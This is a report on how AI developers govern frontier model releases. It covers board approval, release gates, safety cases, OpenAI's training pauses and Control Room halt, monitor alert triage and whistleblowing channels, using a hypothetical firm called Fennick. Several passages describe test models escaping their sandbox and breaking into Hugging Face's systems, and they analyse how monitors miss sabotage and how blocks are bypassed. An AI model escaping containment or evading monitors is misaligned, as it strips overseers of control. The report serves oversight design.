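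It is hard to tell how such a dispute would end. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. Before the company listed its shares in November, one of the Trust's four seats on the seven-member board was vacant and the chief executive could break ties, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). If the Trust's three directors had opposed a release and the other three had supported it, the release would have gone ahead. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board on such questions.

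### OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from across the company, makes recommendations to leadership (OpenAI, 2025). The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI draws on the group's recommendations when it records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, but it does not promise to reply when the group disagrees.

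The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, can overrule that decision. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gave the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Its chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend all board meetings. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests.

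On paper, this is a much stronger check than Anthropic's, and the committee has used it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice and met no resistance, and that its requests for more data had delayed models on many other occasions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, quotes this testimony but adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows when or why the committee stepped in. The group found no public evidence that the committee's part-time directors have their own staff, and OpenAI has not explained which decisions count as "safety and security". Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings only as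 a non-voting observer.

The committee's power over releases may not help when the danger comes from a model that OpenAI has not released. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's responders had connected suspicious activity to the test on June 27, according to Not For Private Gain, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The company resumed its hacking tests on July 7, three days after the agents had crashed an internal server. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. The staff watching the test most needed the power to stop it and a reason to use that power early.

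### Microsoft and Google DeepMind

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from February 2025, also leaves the final decision to executives, in this case those responsible for the company's AI governance program, or their delegates. They receive the test results and a written recommendation, which must include an argument that the safeguards are adequate and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

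The version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* published that same month named three internal councils that might approve the company's response when a model reached a warning threshold. It joined their names with "and/or", so a reader could not tell which of them had to agree, and an employee with an objection might not have been able to tell either.

### Disputes over whether a release needed approval

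OpenAI and Microsoft once shared a Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review and approve new models before the public could use them. The best-documented disputes about it concern whether anyone had to ask for its approval and whether anyone had asked.

In 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Kevin Roose of The New York Times that he had heard the test used an unreleased version of GPT-4 without the joint board's approval. Roose's article, *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a "Reckless" Race for Dominance* (2024), at first included Microsoft's denial that the tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Microsoft later corrected itself, saying that a small test had mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the joint board had not reviewed the test beforehand but had approved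 it afterward.

OpenAI's directors learned of this by accident, according to Keach Hagey's *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (2025), in The Wall Street Journal. An employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, asked for proof and found that the joint board had approved only one.

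In 2023, by Hagey's account, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need to go through the joint board. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who denied having said this. The directors fired Altman that November. Stokel-Walker recounts that an independent review later concluded that they did so because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety. OpenAI has relied on that review, but the review does not settle who was right about GPT-4 Turbo.

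The problem in these accounts was that people who wanted to proceed could say the joint board had approved something, or did not need to, and others had to check. Nobody complains that the board judged a model badly. A company can fix much of the problem with little effort. Fennick could let only the approving body declare its approval unnecessary, and have the engineers who switch a model on refuse to do so without a written decision from that body.

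### Should the board decide in advance?

Leaving approval to executives has advantages. They work with the models every day, while directors depend on management for most of what they know. A board that had to approve every release would probably either slow the company down a great deal or approve most releases with little scrutiny. The second outcome might be worse than no board approval, since executives could then cite the board's approval to justify a release.

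The case for prior approval rests on commercial pressure. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) imagines a company that has already promised customers a product and reserved computing capacity for its launch. The safety team wants more testing, but the chief financial officer expects a shortfall in the quarter's results. If directors learn of the release afterward, they can only ask the chief executive to withdraw a product that people already use, and withdrawing it doesn't take back information that an attacker already has.

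Directors feel this pressure too. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, said of the OpenAI directors who sit on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". A power can also be too drastic to use well. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. He was back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. A board that can delay a single model would face much less resistance. Kolter's testimony suggests that such delays are workable, though he was describing his own committee at a trial in which OpenAI was a defendant.

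One compromise is to involve the board only when a model is much more capable than earlier ones. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, suggest that Anthropic could require board approval for models above a set level of capability, which they think would cost relatively little. That seems right. A company crosses such levels rarely enough for directors to spend several days on each decision, and these are the releases for which past experience is the poorest guide. Fennick might divide the work like this:

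| Decision | Who proposes | Who approves | Who must get an answer to an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new filter that passes the test | An engineer | A named member of the chief risk officer's staff | Other teams that use the filter |
| A new model in the same range on the laboratory test as the last | The head of the team releasing it | The chief executive | The chief risk officer, who can take the dispute to the board's safety committee |
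| The first model in a higher range, for internal or public use | The chief executive | The board's safety committee | The chief risk officer, biologists and security staff |
| A restart after an emergency stop | The head of the team affected | The chief risk officer | The person who stopped it |

The model that scored 77% falls in the third row, because the biologists think better prompting could raise its score above 80%. The assistant team will probably miss its Monday launch.

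Fennick also has to be able to afford the delay. If a 90-day delay would cause a financial crisis, the committee could rarely use its power to refuse. Sharma proposes that the chief financial officer work out what a 90-day delay would cost before anyone approves a launch, including continuing computing bills and the promises to customers that the company would break. Sharma would also require anyone who overrides a pause to record their name and reasons before the release.

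### Evidence from American banks

There is some evidence that powerful risk managers reduce risk at banks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at large US bank holding companies. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, ranked among its five best-paid people and was highly paid relative to the chief executive. It also scored higher if its board's risk committee met often and included an independent director with banking experience.

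They compared this index with tail risk, the risk of rare but very large losses, which they measured by the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 crisis had lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during it, and their profits and share prices held up better. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year also tended to have lower tail risk the next year.

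The risk managers may not have caused the difference, because a cautious bank might both pay its chief risk officer well and avoid dangerous loans. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to account for this by also comparing each bank with itself over time, but a bank that becomes more cautious could change both its pay and its lending at once.

Share price is a worse measure of harm for AI developers than for banks. A bank's shareholders lose money when its loans go bad, so its share price is a reasonable sign of the risks it took. An AI developer's share price might not reflect the risk of an epidemic, since outsiders would bear most of the harm. Banks also have long records of defaults, which a chief risk officer can use to win an argument with a trading desk, while the Responsible Scaling Officer has far less evidence of this kind.

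The parts of the index are still worth checking at an AI developer because they are hard to fake. An outsider could ask how the head of risk's pay compares with the head of product's, how often the safety committee meets, and whether its members understand the technology. Kolter, a machine-learning professor, chairs OpenAI's committee. Anthropic's Trust recently added Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Anthropic (2026) introduced him by citing his experience of the 2008 crisis. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Nobody can yet repeat the bank study to find out which kind of expertise matters more, because only about a dozen developers publish safety frameworks and there is no agreed measure of how much risk each of them takes.

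## Building the rules into development and release

Under Fennick's division of powers, the board's safety committee must approve the model that scored 77% before anyone uses it, and the committee has not met yet. But an engineer on the assistant team has an account that still lets her switch the app to the new model on Monday morning. Whether she does depends on how Fennick enforces its rule.

### Written duties, sign-offs and technical blocks

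The weakest form of enforcement is a written duty. Fennick's policy requires the engineer to wait for approval, and Fennick relies on her to know the policy and obey it. A duty takes little time to put in place, perhaps a few days of writing and an hour of training per employee, and it can cover situations where nobody has had time to build anything better. But when a new employee has never heard of the rule, or a busy one decides that it doesn't apply to a small change, usually nobody finds out.

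A required sign-off means a second person has to approve the release and leave a record of the approval. This takes up reviewers' time and makes everyone else wait. If Fennick's teams make 40 changes a week and each takes two hours to review, it needs two full-time reviewers. Sign-offs fail when reviewers approve things they haven't read, when the version that goes live differs from the one they saw, or when somebody releases a change without asking.

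With a technical block, the company prevents a team from going ahead by withholding something the team needs, such as computing power for a training run, the credentials that give people and software access to a model, or the right to put a model into a product. Blocks are hard to build and maintain, and a faulty one stops legitimate work. They typically fail because there is a way around them, such as an old account with administrator rights or a server that the block doesn't cover. A block can make a sign-off very hard to avoid, but it cannot replace one, because software can check only that an approval exists, not that the reviewer thought about it.

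xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a sign-off without an effective block in May 2025. Somebody changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) of the version of its chatbot Grok that replies to posts on X. Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa under posts about unrelated subjects. In a statement that week, xAI said that the change was unauthorized and had bypassed its code review process for prompts. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. Only the extra checks could have prevented the change. The other two measures would have helped people notice it sooner.

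It was also a very small change, just new instructions for an existing model. A company that applies its gates only to new models would not have applied one to this change.

Fennick could build its block by having the committee's secretary sign a digital record whenever the committee approves a release. The record would contain a fingerprint of the model, its system prompt and its filter, which is a short code computed from the files that changes if anyone alters them. It would also state who may use the model and when the approval expires. Before loading the model, Fennick's servers would compute the fingerprint again and continue only if it matches and the approval hasn't expired. An engineer who rewrites one line of the prompt would therefore need a new signature. The few people who maintain the servers could still defeat the block, so Fennick should require two of them to agree to any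 change to it.

### Five gates

A large model passes at least five points at which Fennick can withhold something. The evidence in this table is illustrative.

| Gate | Evidence the team must bring | What happens if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a large training run | A forecast of the laboratory score, a plan for the safeguards that score would require, and a test of the security around the model | The team gets no computing power for the run, though smaller experiments continue |
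| Internal use | Early laboratory results, tests of whether the model evades restrictions, and proof that monitoring and the emergency stop work | The model stays in a sealed research environment |
| Limited release | Results of the filter test and a list of vetted customers with the uses allowed to each | Customers' accounts cannot reach the model |
| General release | Simulations of whole attacks, outside testers' findings, and an explanation of every serious alert so far | Only the vetted customers keep access |
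| Major update | A repeat of every test whose result the update could change | The previous version keeps running |

In every row, if evidence is missing, nothing changes. This matters because a team is probably more likely to bring an unfinished test than a failed one, and under deadline pressure an unfinished test is easy to treat as a pass. The last row needs some care because an update may fix a dangerous fault, which would make keeping the old version riskier. Fennick could let changes that only tighten a safeguard go live at once and test them the same day.

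The first gate needs a definition of "large". If Fennick set the threshold at $20 million of computing, a team could avoid it by splitting one run into three of $7 million each. The software that allocates computing power should therefore add up all the runs that build on the same model. Training can also last for months, and a model may acquire a dangerous ability partway through, so the safety policies that METR compared provide for evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment.

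OpenAI now has a similar sequence. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model moves to the next stage, both it and its safeguards must pass a safety review. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the evidence OpenAI gathers before staff can use a model in their ordinary work. OpenAI tests the model for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and replays records of past jobs by Codex, its coding tool, to see how the new model tends to behave. By then, the filters against hacking and biological misuse must have the same settings as in public products.

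Before general release, OpenAI runs more tests, attacks the safeguards with automated tools and reviews the alerts raised during staff use. Outside testers examine the most capable models. OpenAI also offers some stronger abilities only to vetted cybersecurity defenders and life scientists. The company says it may stop training or withhold the model if the evidence is insufficient.

### Safety cases

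A safety case explains why test results are good enough, which a list of results does not. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed extending safety cases to training itself. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. The word "continuing" implies that a run already under way could lose permission to proceed.

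OpenAI's guidelines call for the documentation to cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of cases in which models misbehaved. Full safety cases remain an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity. For now, the guidelines require organized documentation, which may fall well short of a convincing argument.

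Suppose Fennick's research agents team wants to run a new model on the company's code for three months. Its safety case might claim that the agents will not do serious damage before somebody stops them. To support this, the team would argue that:

- the agents cannot reach anything outside three listed systems, because testers spent two weeks trying to break out and failed;
- the monitor catches most sabotage, because it caught 47 of 50 attempts that testers planted;
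- people can stop the agents within a minute, because they did so in each of ten unannounced drills.

Reviewers can challenge each of these separately. They might point out that the planted sabotage was cruder than anything a capable model would try, or that a minute is long enough to delete a database. The team should also state what would invalidate the case, such as access to a fourth system or a different monitor. Software can then enforce part of the gate by refusing to run the agents after any such change, but people still have to decide whether 47 out of 50 is enough.

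This reliance on judgment is one reason to doubt safety cases as a way of controlling the pace of AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks they are the wrong tool for that at present and prefers limits on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes that contested judgment calls about blocking models "seem intractable to avoid" given the state of the science. A compute limit is easier to check because a machine can count chips but cannot assess the argument in a safety case. But the limit would apply equally to careful and reckless projects, so a company deciding whether to release a particular model still needs something like a safety case.

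### How OpenAI paused its training

OpenAI made these changes after its models, during training and testing, reached systems and networks that its controls should have blocked. It had also begun to suspect that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had hacking abilities at "Critical", the highest level in its older framework.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the first measures on August 18. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold until smaller runs produced more evidence that the model would behave well. Many other jobs involving Astra could not resume until staff had moved them to more secure environments, starting with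 safety research. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research".

A written rule covered part of this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches Critical, whether or not the company plans to release the model. But OpenAI said it now needed to go beyond the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that the company was rewriting the document. OpenAI's leaders seem to have made much of the August decision before starting on the rules.

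From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI paused again, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models. The monitoring system had detected the incident behind this pause within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. According to 日本時事新聞, it then took about two and a half hours to stop the job. Under the August rules, OpenAI expected staff to pause an activity after an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If the September alert was of this kind, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

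### The 35-second halt

OpenAI's *Control Room* has since described a central system that could block a model much faster. The system tracks the models running across OpenAI's research computers and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

The Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how Control Room stops a research job. Each job must request permission whenever it needs more output from the model. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as ended, and the servers reject its next request. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the servers briefly store earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. Because the servers block the requests, this works even if the researcher who wrote the job didn't include a way to stop it.

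If Control Room crashes, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse every request until it is working again, so no one can get around the block by disabling Control Room. However, one software fault could stop all of OpenAI's frontier research. Fennick would want to test such a system on a quiet weekend before relying on it.

The 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to stop the job. Almost all of the delay in September came before that decision, so a faster switch alone would have saved very little time. Automatic stopping probably matters more. OpenAI's monitors can now suspend a job automatically if the risk seems high enough, and they do so when they detect that a model in the research environment has reached the internet. Stopping a job still cannot undo what the model has already done. Control Room covers all research on frontier models, and OpenAI is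 extending it to other research. OpenAI says it already has other ways to shut down models in its public products.

The monitoring is expensive. In August, OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored, although this varied a lot between jobs. OpenAI did not disclose how much of its total activity it monitored, so readers cannot calculate the cost to the whole company from this figure. Suppose Fennick spends $200 million a year on running its models, including $50 million on research agents. At OpenAI's rate, monitoring only the agents would cost $10 million, or 5% of the total, while monitoring everything would cost $40 million. A chief financial officer would probably ask whether the cheaper option was safe enough.

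### Anthropic's three decisions

In August, Anthropic had said that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page risk report. Its leaders had become more cautious by November 30, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described several voluntary measures that the company hoped "to formalize over time". Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive. Three of the measures restrict what its teams may do:

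- Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, from November until at least January.
- It had paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.
- As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using that model in research to make future models more capable.

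All three are decisions by the company's leadership, and each leaves work for whoever has to turn it into a rule.

The training delay is the easiest to enforce, because pretraining needs a huge number of chips and Anthropic can withhold them. It is harder to know when the delay should end. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei explains that the next models will need "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Anthropic may not meet that standard by January. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that the company would extend the delay if necessary, which suggests that meeting the standard takes priority over the date. Staff would then need to know which tests the security and the training methods have to pass.

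A company can also easily enforce a pause on general releases by withholding deployment rights. Someone still has to define how much the filters must improve, and how many selected customers can have a model before its release counts as general.

The 14-day wait is the most difficult rule to build in. The wording that Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* forbids only "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". This leaves unclear whether an engineer may ask the new model to fix a fault in software that prepares training data, or whether a safety researcher may use it to develop a method that also makes models more capable. Amodei describes the use of AI to improve AI as a broad spectrum that includes many mundane tasks. Anthropic also has to decide which models advance the frontier and when their training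 has finished.

If Fennick adopted the same rule, it could avoid most of these arguments by limiting access to the new model to its safety and testing staff for 14 days. That would stop some harmless work, but a server can check a user's identity far more easily than their purpose.

### How much difference do the delays make?

Using a model, the AI Futures Project estimates that postponing pretraining for six weeks, while other research continues, would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

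The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the model, provided Anthropic maintains it throughout a period of rapid AI progress. It would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposes for a future law would increase these delays to about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. Lifland stresses that these estimates are highly uncertain.

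Häggström, who wants companies to stop altogether, finds the 14-day wait almost absurdly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, might follow once AI begins to improve itself rapidly. The waits would then total 84 days.

Amodei, by contrast, calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, since the delay may use up much of Anthropic's lead while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives.

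But Anthropic said the delay was meant to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and the forecast does not measure whether the company will have done either by January. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, argued after OpenAI's August pause that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than delay for a fixed period. By that test, a three-day pause could be more useful than a six-month one. Outsiders cannot apply the test to Anthropic's delay until the company publishes the standard it has to meet.

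### Gates that leave out internal use

Many published rules apply mainly when a company releases a model to the public. At "High", the level below Critical, the Preparedness Framework requires sufficient safeguards before deployment but not during development. OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework covers models it has deployed externally, but covers internal ones only "in some cases", for risks from models that circumvent oversight.

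There is a reasonable argument for treating internal use more lightly. Employees are fewer than customers, and the company knows who they are. Their experience with a model is also some of the best evidence about whether to release it. Fennick could never collect that evidence if it had to have it before letting staff try the model.

OpenAI's reasons for tightening controls on research support applying rules before public release. Models in research may not have finished their safety training. Researchers sometimes use them on a much larger scale than customers do, and OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. Training also involves huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually. When staff begin to use a model in their ordinary work, it may gain access to the internet, internal messages and the company's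 source code. The model mainly responsible for the July break-in at Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so a check at public release would not have applied to it.

Internal use therefore needs its own gate, which should require different evidence. Fennick can worry less about strangers misusing the model and more about what the model might do with its access. OpenAI's new review before staff use is one such gate. Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and Lifland supports this.

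Fennick also has to decide when internal use begins. The research agents team might try a new model on ten small tasks, find it useful and have 5,000 agents running a month later, without making any decision that felt like a launch. A technical block can set a clear starting point by keeping the model inside the sealed research environment until someone signs a record for internal use. The record can also cap the number of agents and list the systems they may reach. If the committee has approved 50 agents, the servers won't start a fifty-first.

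## Escalating incidents and concerns

Fennick's servers can limit the research agents team to 50 agents, but they cannot detect whether one of those agents is copying passwords it found in a log file. Someone has to notice and alert a person with the authority to act in time. Escalation means passing a decision, incident or concern to someone with more authority, under stated triggers and deadlines.

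A company usually hears of trouble when a monitor or a team detects an event, such as an agent trying to log in to a server that isn't on its approved list, or when an employee has a concern, such as a suspicion that her manager reran a test until it passed. Events need a quick response, and the whole duty team can hear about them without harm. A concern can often wait a few days, but it may be about the person who would normally deal with it, and the employee may fear for her job. A single process for both would probably respond to events too slowly and reveal concerns to too many people.

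On both paths, the company should decide in advance what triggers an escalation, who receives it, how long they have to respond, what happens in the meantime, and what happens if nobody answers. The last of these is easy to forget, but it matters a great deal at night, when people are less likely to answer.

### From an alarm to a decision

OpenAI summarises its AI Safety Incident Response Plan in its governance framework. The company may learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, an employee, a user's complaint, a regulator or the press. Staff then decide whether it counts as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which internal teams to notify. Response teams contain the problem, look for its cause, work on a lasting fix and check whether the company has to tell the authorities.

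The published summary contains no deadlines and no default. It also mentions a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents. An AI agent that breaks into another company's servers would seem to fall under both plans, so OpenAI's staff need to know beforehand which team takes charge.

OpenAI set its time limits in August 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's tool use and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. An alert about a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams, which then have another 30 minutes to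 rule out a false alarm. A dangerous agent could therefore run for about an hour even if every deadline is met.

The best part of this rule is that the default is to pause, so the people who want to continue have to produce the evidence. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. In June, its responders looked at suspicious activity and advised against stopping the test.

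OpenAI has since replayed the records of the July break-in through its new monitors, which flagged it more than 30 hours ahead, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). That would have been plenty of time to respond. But the people running the replay knew there was a break-in to find, and the result doesn't show how many false alarms the same monitors would have raised that day. If there had been hundreds, the real alert could have gone unreviewed for those 30 hours.

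### A thousand alerts a day

Suppose Fennick has grown, and its agents now carry out a million runs a day, of which 10 are truly concerning. Its monitor catches 90% of concerning runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. (These figures are illustrative.) Each day it produces:

10 × 0.9 = 9 real alerts

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

That makes about 1,009 alerts, and fewer than 1 in 100 are real. If a person takes 10 minutes to review each one, Fennick needs 168 hours of review every day.

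This is equivalent to seven people reviewing alerts around the clock. If a reviewer can read carefully for six hours a shift, Fennick needs 28 shifts a day. Since people work five days out of seven, it has to employ about 40 reviewers, before allowing for holidays or illness. It also needs spare capacity, because alerts arrive in bunches and a team with just enough people for the average load will fall behind when they do.

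The obvious response is to buy a better monitor, but it matters a lot which way the monitor is better.

| Monitor | Concerning runs caught per day | Alerts per day | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, with 0.1% false alarms | 9 | 1,009 | 168 |
| Catches 99%, with 0.1% false alarms | 9.9 | 1,010 | 168 |
| Catches 90%, with 0.01% false alarms | 9 | 109 | 18 |
| Catches 60%, with 0.01% false alarms | 6 | 106 | 18 |

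Almost all of the work comes from false alarms, so catching more real incidents barely changes the number of staff needed. Cutting false alarms tenfold reduces the team from about 40 people to four or five. The easiest way to do that is to make the monitor less sensitive, but as the last row shows, Fennick then misses four concerning runs a day instead of one, and a manager who looks only at the workload would not notice.

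Fennick could instead copy OpenAI and put an automated investigator between the monitor and the reviewers. Suppose the investigator dismisses 95% of the false alarms but also wrongly dismisses one of the nine real alerts each day. The reviewers would then receive about 58 alerts a day and need less than 10 hours to review them. To check for mistakes, they could also read a random 5% of the alerts the investigator dismisses, which would take about eight more hours. They would probably miss the wrongly dismissed alert on any given day, but over a month they would have about a 79% chance of finding at least one. That would be enough to learn that the investigator dismisses some real alerts, though far too late to stop most of the incidents.

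### Severity levels

Even 58 alerts a day are too many to send to the chief risk officer. Fennick therefore needs severity levels, and each level should determine how much work stops while people decide what to do. Suspending one agent's run causes little disruption, and automatically suspending every run the monitor flagged would delay only about 1 run in 1,000. Stopping all research is far more disruptive, and a company that did it for every alert would soon switch off the monitor.

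| Level | Trigger | Who must respond | Deadline | In the meantime | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | The investigator dismisses an alert | A reviewer, for a random 5% | One week | The run continues | The monthly report to the chief risk officer lists the alert as unread |
| Serious | The investigator cannot dismiss an alert | The reviewer on duty | 30 minutes | The run stays suspended | The run remains suspended and the duty manager takes over the alert |
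| Emergency | An agent has probably got out of its permitted systems, or a dangerous answer has reached a user | The duty manager and the chief risk officer's deputy | 30 minutes | Every run of the same job stops, or the affected product goes offline | Everything that uses the model stops, and the chief executive gets a call |

The chair of the board's safety committee should hear about every confirmed emergency within a day.

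Several alerts together may be worrying even if each looks harmless, so Fennick could add a rule that three similar routine alerts in a week, from any of its teams, count as one serious alert. Software can do this counting, so the count won't be influenced by deadlines or by reluctance to embarrass a colleague.

Fewer than 1 in 100 of the monitor's alerts are real, so the duty manager will usually be waking people up for a false alarm. If colleagues complain each time, the manager will start waiting for more evidence. Fennick should expect many false emergencies and accept them as normal, just as a hospital accepts that most chest pains are not heart attacks.

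### Concerns that no monitor would raise

Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees wrote to top executives to warn them about security, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), an article by New York Times reporters in The Straits Times. According to Constantin, the employees complained that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time.

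The warning reached executives with the power to act on it, but they were also responsible for the schedule, and apparently nothing obliged them to investigate or tell anyone else. A group of House Democrats later complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered their questions in August.

A concerns path should make it difficult for one busy executive to end the matter with a reply. Fennick might use these rules:

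| Concern | Who receives it | Deadline | In the meantime | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody broke a rule, or a serious risk has no rule | The chief risk officer or the head of audit, as the employee prefers | Two working days to acknowledge it, 20 to decide | The recipient preserves the relevant records | The chair of the board's safety committee receives the employee's original text |
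| Something dangerous is happening now | The engineer on duty, as well as either of those officers | One hour | The engineer may stop the activity | The concern becomes an emergency event |
| The chief risk officer or chief executive is involved | The chair of the safety committee | Two working days to acknowledge it, 20 to decide | The person named has no access to the report | The full committee takes it up at a special meeting |

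Under these rules, the two OpenAI employees would have had a written decision or a director's attention within about a month. Sending the original text matters because the person who failed to answer it is unlikely to write a harsh summary.

### Anthropic's reporting channel

Anthropic publishes more detail than most developers about how staff can raise concerns. Staff can report possible noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, anonymously or under their own names, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not work under that officer. The company promises to investigate promptly, correct any confirmed noncompliance, document its findings and protect the person who reported from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise a company, to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns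 in public.

The board receives a quarterly update on all such reports, whether or not the investigation supported them. If the updates covered only supported reports, a recipient could keep a report from the directors by deciding that it had no merit. If Anthropic confirms a report that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may also tell the public.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves models and interprets the policy, is also the person most likely to receive a report. Staff therefore need another route when the report is about that officer. In the December 2025 version of the reporting policy, such reports went to Anthropic's president, according to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies. Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy now requires at least one recipient to be a board member. This is an improvement, but Anthropic's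 chief executive sits on the board and shares the officer's power to approve models. The rule would be stronger if it required a director who does not work for the company.

Anthropic uses an outside tool called NAVEX for anonymous reports. The reporter gets a password and can return later to answer questions or add documents. Investigators often need this, since a note that a test "looked wrong" is hard to pursue if they can't ask which test.

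Under Anthropic's reporting policy, an informal conversation does not start an investigation until it becomes a formal report. This makes sense because an engineer may want to ask whether something is a problem before accusing a colleague, and she would be less likely to ask if every question started an investigation. But she may also leave thinking she has reported the problem, while the person she spoke to thinks they just had a chat. The board's quarterly update would then omit her concern. Fennick could keep the rule and reduce this risk by requiring any manager who hears a concern to ask, "Do you want this to be a report?" and to send the employee a one-line record of the answer.

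AIWI also points out that this is not a complete whistleblowing policy. It covers departures from the Responsible Scaling Policy, while other policies, which Anthropic had not published, cover different misconduct. This leaves a gap as the Responsible Scaling Policy relies more on judgment. If the company follows every procedure and judges its safety argument to be strong, an employee who thinks the argument is weak has no noncompliance to report. Fennick's table therefore also allows reports of serious risks that no rule covers.

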